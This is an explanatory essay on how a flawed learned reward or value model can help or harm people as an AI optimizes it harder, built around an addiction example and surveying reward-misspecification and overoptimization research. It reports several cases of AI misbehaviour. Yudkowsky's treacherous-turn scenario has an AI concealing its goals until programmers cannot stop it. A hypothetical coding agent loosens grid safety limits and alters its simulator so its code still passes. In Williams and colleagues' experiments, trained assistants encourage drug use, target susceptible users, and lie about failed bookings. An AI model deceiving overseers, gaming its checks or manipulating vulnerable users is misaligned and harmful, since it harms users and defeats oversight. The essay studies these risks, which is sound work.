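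Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how wrong the standard models of behaviour can be before the learned values go wrong too. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no margin for error, while one that assumes noisy choices can tolerate many kinds of noise and still find the best policy, provided that the person's most frequent action in each situation is really the best one for them. This condition is reasonable for a good driver but often fails in addiction. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to. The test is strict, since the learned rewards must recommend exactly the right policies. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount rate to do only limited damage, but they do not prove this.

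They also show that, even when the model of behaviour is correct, rewards learned with any of the standard models may recommend the wrong policies after the effects of actions change. This matters for reversals because gains in capability often change those effects. For example, withholding a drug has different effects once a treatment is available, so a value model that fits all the evidence from before the treatment may recommend the wrong action afterwards.

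Some people's choices improve as they learn, which may make their values easier to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner: one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time, and one who gradually settles into a noisy version of the best policy. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and shows that others can have none. These assumptions might suit a patient who is finding out which treatment works for her, but they don't suit someone whose dependence is getting worse.

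### Means learned as ends

A value learner can also go wrong with consistent people, by mistaking a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can only order from a menu should order vegetables in both cases. One that can develop new dishes should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, and try to make a healthier ice cream if she doesn't. With the correct value model, the stronger assistant therefore reverses the weaker one's choice only if she dislikes vegetables.

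They describe this kind of error as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × long-run value

β measures how much the learner confuses means with ends. At β = 0 it has learned the true reward, and at β = 1 it has learned only how promising each situation is. Rescaling the learned reward or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

A small β can be enough to cause serious harm. In the three-state example, the goal is worth 20 and the average wait is 50 steps, as before. The intermediate state has a true reward of −1, but its long-run value relative to the common state is about 18.3, almost as high as the goal's 19.6. With β = 0.1, its learned reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.3, or about 0.93. Staying there earns 0.93 per step in learned reward, while going round to the goal earns about 0.40, so the agent stays, which is the worst it could do. It gets stuck there at any β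 above about 0.07.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for the three-state example. If β stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent that best optimizes the learned reward gets stuck when the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show that ordinary reward learning can produce the mixture because people judge short clips partly by what they expect to happen next. Suppose people compare pairs of one-step clips that start in the same situation. If the comparisons link every situation to the others, and people judge long-run value correctly, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1. Longer clips give some mixture of reward and long-run value.

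Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar result from 2018 experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung instead of going for the key. This is only one game, though, and Marklund and colleagues expect the confusion in real reward models to be messier than their formula describes.

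The same error can prevent a reversal that ought to happen. Suppose a woman smokes only because it relieves her stress. The relief is worth 10 points to her and the damage to her health subtracts 4, so the habit is worth 6. A learner has only seen her relieve her stress by smoking, so it might credit the 10 points to relief, to smoking itself, or partly to each. It scores the health damage correctly.

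| What the helper provides | True values | Learned values, half credited to smoking | Learned values, all credited to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A treatment that relieves her stress | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A weak helper that can provide only cigarettes or nothing supplies cigarettes under all three sets of values, and it scores them correctly. A strong helper can offer a treatment that relieves her stress completely, so it should stop supplying cigarettes. But if the value model credits a share m of the 10 points to smoking, the treatment scores 10(1 − m), which is higher than the cigarettes' score of 6 only when m is below 0.4. If m is above 0.4, the strong helper keeps supplying cigarettes.

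In the drug example, a good enough treatment made up for the error in the learned values. Here the treatment already works perfectly, and making the helper more capable might only give it better ways of supplying cigarettes. Correcting the value model would require evidence of how she feels when she has relief without smoking, which a helper that offers her only cigarettes will never produce.

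## When the stronger optimizer does the harm

In the drug example, a more capable helper made a better choice although nobody had corrected its values. An even more capable helper can choose badly again. Suppose a third helper can alter the man's brain so that he permanently feels the relief of satisfied craving and does nothing else with his life. This outcome has s = 150 and h = 0, so it scores 150 under U and 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 under V. The helper can also offer the treatment that works 60% of the time, which scores 60 under both.

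| Helper | What it does | U | V | Best V available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Supplies the drug | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong | Treats the dependence | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Very strong | Engineers permanent relief | 150 | 37.5 | 60 |

The helper goes from harming the man to helping him and back to harming him, all with the same U. A better treatment would not prevent the return to harm, because even a guaranteed cure scores only 100 under U. It would increase the man's loss from 22.5 units of V to 62.5.

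"Harm" here means doing worse than the best available plan, and 37.5 is still far more than the 5 he got from the weak helper. But the same error can also leave him worse off than he would be with no helper. If the procedure also ruins his health, so that h = −60, it scores 90 under U, which still beats treatment, but −22.5 under V, which is below the zero for a relapse.

The amount of relief matters too. If the procedure leaves h at zero, a helper using U prefers it to treatment once s is above 60, but under V it is better only when s is above 240. The loss is greatest just above 60, where the man gets 15 units of V instead of 60. Most people would probably deny that the procedure is better even above 240, which suggests that a simple weighted sum poorly describes what the man values when s is far outside anything people have experienced. A learner faces the same problem with U, because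 its data come from ordinary lives.

### Context disasters

Arbital's article on context disasters sets out the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In its main example, an AI's goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful to them. Once it is more capable, it could give them heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill every galaxy it can reach with microscopic smiley faces.

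The goal is the same throughout. Making people truly happy would still score well because it would produce more smiles than usual, but the smiley faces would score far higher. Likewise, recovery in the drug example still scores 100 under U, which is high but no longer the highest score.

To state this formally, let a be the plan with the highest expected U in a narrow option set A, and let b be the plan with the highest expected U in a wider option set B. EV is expected V, and zero is the value of never running the AI. Wider options cause a context disaster when:

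EV(a) > 0 and EV(b) < 0

The version that ruins his health meets this definition, but permanent relief at V = 37.5 does not if the man would have relapsed without a helper.

The account also covers deliberate deception, in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". It differs from the case above in what the AI expects while it is still weak:

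| | Programmers' forecast of V under plan a | AI's forecast of V under plan a | AI's later forecast of V under plan b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider options, no deception | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Treacherous turn | Positive | Negative | Negative |

A deceptive AI behaves well now as part of a plan that it already expects to end badly for people. In one version of the story, the AI works out that heroin would produce a great deal of what it counts as happiness. But it remembers that its programmers changed its goals after it tickled people to make them smile, so it doesn't give anyone heroin until it is powerful enough to ignore the programmers.

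The drug helper has no such plan. It treats the man because treatment has the highest expected U of anything it can do, and it would have no reason to hide this. It causes harm later, when it gains an option with higher expected U. A weak system can therefore be completely honest in a safety test and still become harmful.

Programmers will usually block bad behaviour they notice, but Yudkowsky expects a smarter version of the system to find a similar option they did not block. In the same way, a rule against heroin would not cover a new drug with the same effects.

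Better foresight can have a similar effect. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes an AI whose designers define human values by a flawed formula that refers to human brains. At first, the AI's ignorance of what the formula implies protects people, because the AI takes their objections as evidence and is careful. Then it scans a brain in detail and finds that the formula gives its highest score to feeding people heroin. People shouting "stop!" no longer affects its choice, because it already knows everything about brains that the formula requires.

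### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

In these examples, the value model overrates something specific, such as craving or smiles. But strong optimization can also cause trouble when the errors are random and average out to zero.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

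The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, because luck then contributes less to its high estimate. In a 2007 correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option is 73% in the first case and 98% in the second.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, even when a system searches harder. Searching harder can make the choice worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Arbital gives an example with five options worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100.

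With one option of each kind, an optimizer that picks the higher estimate chooses the bad one about 38% of the time. With five of each, it chooses a bad one about 90% of the time, because at least one of the five wild estimates is nearly always very high. The expected value of its choice falls from about −$1.50 to about −$17, although the proportion of bad options is the same.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to be more sceptical of high estimates, especially unreliable ones. This would work well here if the optimizer knew that the bad options had a standard deviation of $100. But it could also be wrong about that, and a wide search would tend to find the plans whose reliability it had most overestimated.

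Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a related idea, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which rewarded long programs whether or not the extra lines did anything useful. Yudkowsky combines the law with the optimizer's curse to argue that an optimizer searching for high values of U will tend to find plans for which U is much higher than V.

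The damage depends on how common very large errors are. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats U as V plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a plan's expected V is half its U. A plan with a U of 4 has an expected V of 2, and one with a U of 8 has an expected V of 4, so stronger optimization keeps helping. But if huge errors are much more common than hugely valuable plans, the highest scores are almost entirely error. As optimization gets stronger, expected V rises at first and then falls back to what a random plan would achieve.

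A common safeguard against this problem is to penalize a language model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty doesn't protect against a reward model with very large errors.

As long as the error is independent of V, optimizing U is never worse than choosing at random. A reviewer of the essay doubts that independence is realistic. A smile on a human-looking face is normally a good sign that someone is happy, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people. The error isn't independent in the drug example either. It is U − V = 0.75s, which grows with s, and the strongest helper is good at producing s. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless,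 from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### Rewards that leave something out

Optimization can easily do worse than random choice if raising the score uses up resources that people need for other things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as the resources allow.

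Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. The robot raises the two rewarded attributes together, and takes resources from the other two when it needs them:

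| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises to its maximum of 20 and then falls below where it started, while the reward rises throughout. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models.

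Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

That might not be so bad if the lowest level were tolerable. They also find two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level, however low. First, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the limit on resources or make the true value low. This property is called compactness, and steadily diminishing returns to each attribute are one way to get it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

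In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions don't capture when optimizing an incomplete reward does harm. First, the floor may be high enough to prevent a disaster. If the feed had started with 3 for every attribute, its true value would have been 12, and ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement. Second, compactness rules out any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get, but incomplete rewards can still do damage when there is such a limit.

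Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any world in which that attribute falls to its minimum is worse than today's. Optimizing the reward for long enough must then leave people worse off than when they started. This condition is more convincing because it only requires people to compare possible worlds with the present one. But the result is still about the long run, so we can't use it to predict how long the robot will do good before it does harm.

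The model doesn't cover the drug example, because U includes both craving and flourishing and only gets their weights wrong. Neth mentions that the model excludes this kind of error. A more realistic U would probably weight some things wrongly and omit others. For example, it might overrate craving and leave out the man's friendships or his control over his own life.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could benefit from an incomplete reward by repeatedly changing it so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that people use incomplete rewards because they can't measure everything that matters. He suggests stopping the system when things start to get worse, but admits that people may not notice in time.

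### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer must provide to make a goal safe for a very capable agent. The answer depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which they define using two baselines.

One baseline is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants. Such a policy is useless, like the untrained robot that falls over, but it leaves the world as it was. The other baseline is the best expected result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues think this result would usually be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit its goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two baselines.

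One example of the danger is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous, because nobody would accept its changes to the software.

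Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe goal must contain about the designer's true values:

information ≥ D / q

Here q is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an unrelated goal would achieve. If the threshold is x, and an unrelated goal achieves y (its average result plus half a standard deviation), then:

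D = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

With x = 0.5 and y = 0.000001, D is about 9 bits. D is divided by q because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to specify enough of them for the agent to reach at least one. If q is one in a billion, the minimum is about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes.

A developer could supply a gigabyte of data, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing a single outcome could take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these rough guesses.

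The theorem also assumes that the goal is fixed in advance, that the agent knows the exact outcome of each of its policies, and that what the designer values is independent of what the agent can achieve. The assumption most open to objection is that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real value learners generalize, so one that knows it is good for the man to recover in March can infer that it is good for him to recover in April.

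Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent can generalize perfectly within certain groups of outcomes but not between them. In this version, q is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Their argument that q could still be tiny assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable, which seems wrong for many useful groups. Any exact history of the man's recovery is extremely unlikely, but a good helper might bring about one recovery or another half the time. If all recoveries were equally good, q would be at least 0.5 and, with the same D, the minimum would be at most 18 bits. So the paper makes a good case that fixed goals can be dangerous in complicated environments, but it doesn't show that specifying a safe one is impractical.

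Their other main result is more encouraging. They consider an agent that balances its reward against a penalty for departing from the harmless baseline policies. A heavier penalty limits what the agent can do. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, the agent does better than the baseline with some flawed reward and some level of optimization. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the baseline policies may turn out better than others.

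The drug example shows a similar pattern, since the helper does the most good at a middle level of capability. But the law guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, not that every flawed reward will do good at some level of capability. With a large enough error in U, the helper would never treat the man. Less capability is not always safer either, since the weak helper also made the wrong choice.

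### What decides the direction

When an optimizer switches to a new plan, the effect on the person depends on two changes:

change in V = change in U − change in (U − V)

U − V is the amount by which the value model overrates a plan. A perfect maximizer that gains options switches only if U rises, so the new plan is better for the person if U rises by more than the overrating does. The two switches in the drug example compare as follows:

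| Switch | Change in U | Change in overrating | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| From supplying to treating | +40 | −15 | +55 |
| From treating to permanent relief | +90 | +112.5 | −22.5 |

Treatment adds flourishing, which U scores correctly, and removes some of the craving that U overrates. Permanent relief instead replaces 60 units of flourishing with 150 units of satisfied craving, or 2.5 units of craving for each unit of flourishing. U rises whenever the man gains more than 1 unit of satisfied craving for each unit of flourishing he loses, but V rises only if he gains more than 4. The helper therefore harms him whenever a new option offers a rate between 1 and 4.

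Which abilities improve therefore matters more than the overall level of capability. A helper that only got better at treatment would keep treating him. One that got better at both treatment and producing relief would eventually abandon treatment, because p can't exceed 1 but U counts satisfied craving without limit. If a designer capped that count at 40 units, permanent relief would score 40 and the helper would still choose treatment, which scores 60. But the designer would have to know that craving was the feature U overrated.

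## Measurements of one reward model under weak and strong optimization

The drug example shows that a stronger optimizer can either help or harm. To find out which happens in practice, researchers keep a scoring function fixed, strengthen the optimizer, and measure the results with a second score that stands in for V. The second score is usually a formula or another model, because paying people to judge every output would cost too much.

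### Larger agents and hand-written rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote a true reward for each simulation and a total of nine flawed versions, called proxies, across the four. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

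In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road and the agent controls some of them. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the proxy uses average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped their own cars on the slip road instead. The far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars stayed stuck and the average commute got longer. Increasing the agent's size therefore changed the effect of optimizing the same proxy from helpful to harmful.

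The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some size. The damage varied with the kind of error:

| Error in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right things | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same thing | Speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
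| Too narrow a view | Speed near the junction only | 1 | 1 |

The drug example has an error of the first kind, which did the least damage here. But this result comes from only four cases and may depend on the particular weights Pan and colleagues chose. They also found that the true reward of an Atari agent with wrong weights rose at first and then fell as they trained it for longer.

The experiments also varied abilities other than size. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its cars' acceleration, and so more options, left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing gave the policymaking agent better information about infections, and its true reward fell slightly.

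Two of the five failures depend heavily on which reward is treated as the true one. In the COVID simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see the danger. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk but spent more on insulin. This counted as worse because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, though many patients would call it an improvement.

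Greater capability also raised the true reward in one case. A Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger agents flew better, shot less and survived longer, so they earned more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, which also earned a high proxy reward. Like U in the drug example, this proxy gave high scores to both a good plan and a bad one.

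### How the true score rises and falls

Reward models learned from human judgements might behave differently from hand-written proxies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

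They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original system's. For best-of-n, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers, this is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

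The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data. Roughly, α measures how much the optimization helps, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that help. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

To see what this means for best-of-n, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

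| n | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone who tested this reward model only up to n = 100 would see only improvement. The gain would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million, so best-of-n is a mild form of optimization even when n is large. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

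Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so their errors did less damage. Because the curves average over many prompts, they show that heavy optimization made answers worse on average, but not whether the advice on any one question reversed.

### Larger language models against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. They expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the optimization. They called this a brief exploration, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

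Later work found that the size of the model being trained can matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge to compare pairs of their stories. One version of the judge named the better story immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. A larger gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results.

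Larger writers reached higher gold ratings with the immediate judge. With the reasoning judge, the largest writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after around step 130 of training, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at step 320 and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end. Comparing the writers only at the end of training would miss how good the largest had been.

The gold ratings may be misleading. In one run with the immediate judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage began with the same line. To check whether the immediate judge had really produced better stories than the reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues compared them using a different judge, which preferred the immediate judge's stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Like the proxy, a gold model trained on human-written stories can misjudge the strange stories that heavy optimization produces.

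Some evidence also suggests that larger models over-optimize less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. But both models learned directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't hold a value model fixed.

### Limits set by the training data

The amount of optimization that a reward model can withstand also depends on how much evidence it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true score:

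gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit rises with K until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). Further optimization can't raise the limit after that, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best.

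Suppose one answer in a hundred is relevant. With 600 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising at a K of about 2.6, where it is 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at a K of about 8.7, where it is 4.2σ. So 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest true score each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxies, ln M fit the results about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve.

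The limit applies to any method of using the data, but it doesn't predict that the true score will fall after it stops rising. Like the theorem by Marklund and colleagues on safe goals, the proof unrealistically assumes that the true score of one answer gives no information about another's.

### Why a reward model can teach one system and not another

A weak system may also fail to improve under a good reward model. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, and training makes the ones that score above its average more likely. If nearly all its answers score the same, it has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread in scores by the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between an answer's score and the language model's average score.

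Suppose two helpers are learning from U in the drug example, where supplying the drug scores 20 and good treatment scores 60. One helper proposes treatment half the time, so its reward variance is 400. The other proposes it once in a thousand answers, so its variance is 1.6. The first helper will soon learn to treat the man, while the second may still be supplying the drug when training ends.

Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is proportional to 1/variance^(1/3), so if the variance is 250 times smaller, the minimum is about six times as long, other things being equal. They also construct pairs of reward models in which one group of systems learns quickly from the first model and another group learns arbitrarily slowly, while the reverse is true for the second model.

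The same thing happened in their experiments, which used four public reward models to train several small language models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from one language model to another. They also made a reward model by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it improved a language model more slowly than a reward model that ranked only about two-thirds of the pairs correctly.

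This problem is specific to training. With best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that ranks everything correctly is always the best choice. When a trained system keeps supplying the drug, it could therefore be because U is wrong or because the system has tried too few alternatives, and more training would help only in the second case.

### Best-of-n and disempowering answers

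Few experiments measure whether optimization makes an assistant better or worse for its user. The closest is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studies "disempowerment", its term for conversations that distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

The experimenters wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, for example by having a user ask the assistant to make a moral judgement for them. Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 answers to each prompt, and a second model labelled the disempowering ones. The experimenters then used best-of-n to select answers with a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

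The rate of disempowering answers stayed roughly flat as n rose to 32. The comparison included two artificial preference models, one that always picked a disempowering answer if there was one and another that always avoided them. The ordinary preference model did neither consistently.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition that helps to interpret this. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the answers the system would give, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). When n is large, almost all the probability goes to answers with scores near the top. A behaviour becomes more common if the average of u^(n−1) is higher for answers that show it than for answers that don't.

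The direction of the change can therefore depend on n. Suppose half of a system's answers encourage a harmful habit, and that these all fall between the 40th and 90th percentiles of the reward. The helpful answers fill the top 10% and the bottom 40%, perhaps because the reward model likes a well-planned treatment but dislikes a bare refusal. The probability that best-of-n picks an encouraging answer is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ:

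| n | Probability of encouraging the habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 32 | 3% |

This reward model makes the system worse under weak optimization and much better under strong optimization. Swapping the two kinds of answer would reverse the effect.

So a flat average has at least two explanations. The preference model may score disempowering and non-disempowering answers about the same, or it may score disempowering answers higher on some prompts and lower on others. The labels were also noisy, since the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". n = 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5, well below the 10 that Gao and colleagues reached.

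Disempowerment also differs from enabling. A helper that withheld the drug regardless of what the man wanted might count as disempowering him even if he recovered.

### Training on approval from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that stronger optimization made assistants more harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to get approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the assistant's answers. The rule for producing ratings stayed the same while the assistant got better at earning high ratings.

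In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist. Users told it they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and gave it high ratings if it supported them. At first it behaved well in nearly all these conversations. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence, and it became more extreme as training continued.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible in this way, while the rest rated good advice highly. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's.

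Blocking the bad behaviour sometimes produced a subtler version of it. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the assistant learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the experimenters removed harmful conversations from the training data, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

These results fit the version of the drug example that puts a very large weight on satisfied craving, since the score depends on the user's approval just after the answer and ignores recovery a year later. The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Real people with an addiction may not reward encouragement so reliably, although the 2% result means that only a few would need to. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful, but this doesn't show whether size made the problem better or worse.

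None of these experiments shows a system that enables a person's habit under weak optimization and helps the person overcome it under strong optimization of the same reward model. The Riverraid result is somewhat similar, since larger agents did better with a flawed reward, but the task was flying a plane in a video game. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used best-of-n to select answers from a sycophantic system, but it measured whether answers about common misconceptions were truthful.

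This absence is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harm, and Pan and colleagues designed their rewards to be wrong. Experiments like these are much more likely to show a change from help to harm than from harm to help.

### Successive versions of deployed assistants

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) argued that flawed reward models had done little damage so far because AI systems could not yet do very much and were bad at optimizing the learned goal in unfamiliar situations. If she is right, harm could grow as assistants improve.

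Records of real conversations seem to offer a test. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that people were persecuting the user. Other severe risks were rarer. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risks became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average.

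The increase came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't show that more capable models are worse for people. It built up over several months instead of jumping when the models came out. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce the trend without behaving any worse, because when an assistant makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about mistakes, and troubling conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations.

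Even if the same people asked the same questions every year, comparing successive assistants would not isolate the effect of capability, because developers also change the training data, the reward models and the instructions about how to behave. A newer assistant that refuses to encourage drug use may have found a better way to help, or its developer may have trained it to refuse.

Training stages meant mainly to improve capability can also change how an assistant treats people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of three families of open language models. On one measure, sycophancy in the OLMo 3 family rose by 8.0 points when the model learned from example answers and by 2.2 points when it learned from preferences. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In SmolLM3, the rate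 at which the model gave up correct answers under pressure rose from 24.5% to 53.4% when it learned from example answers.

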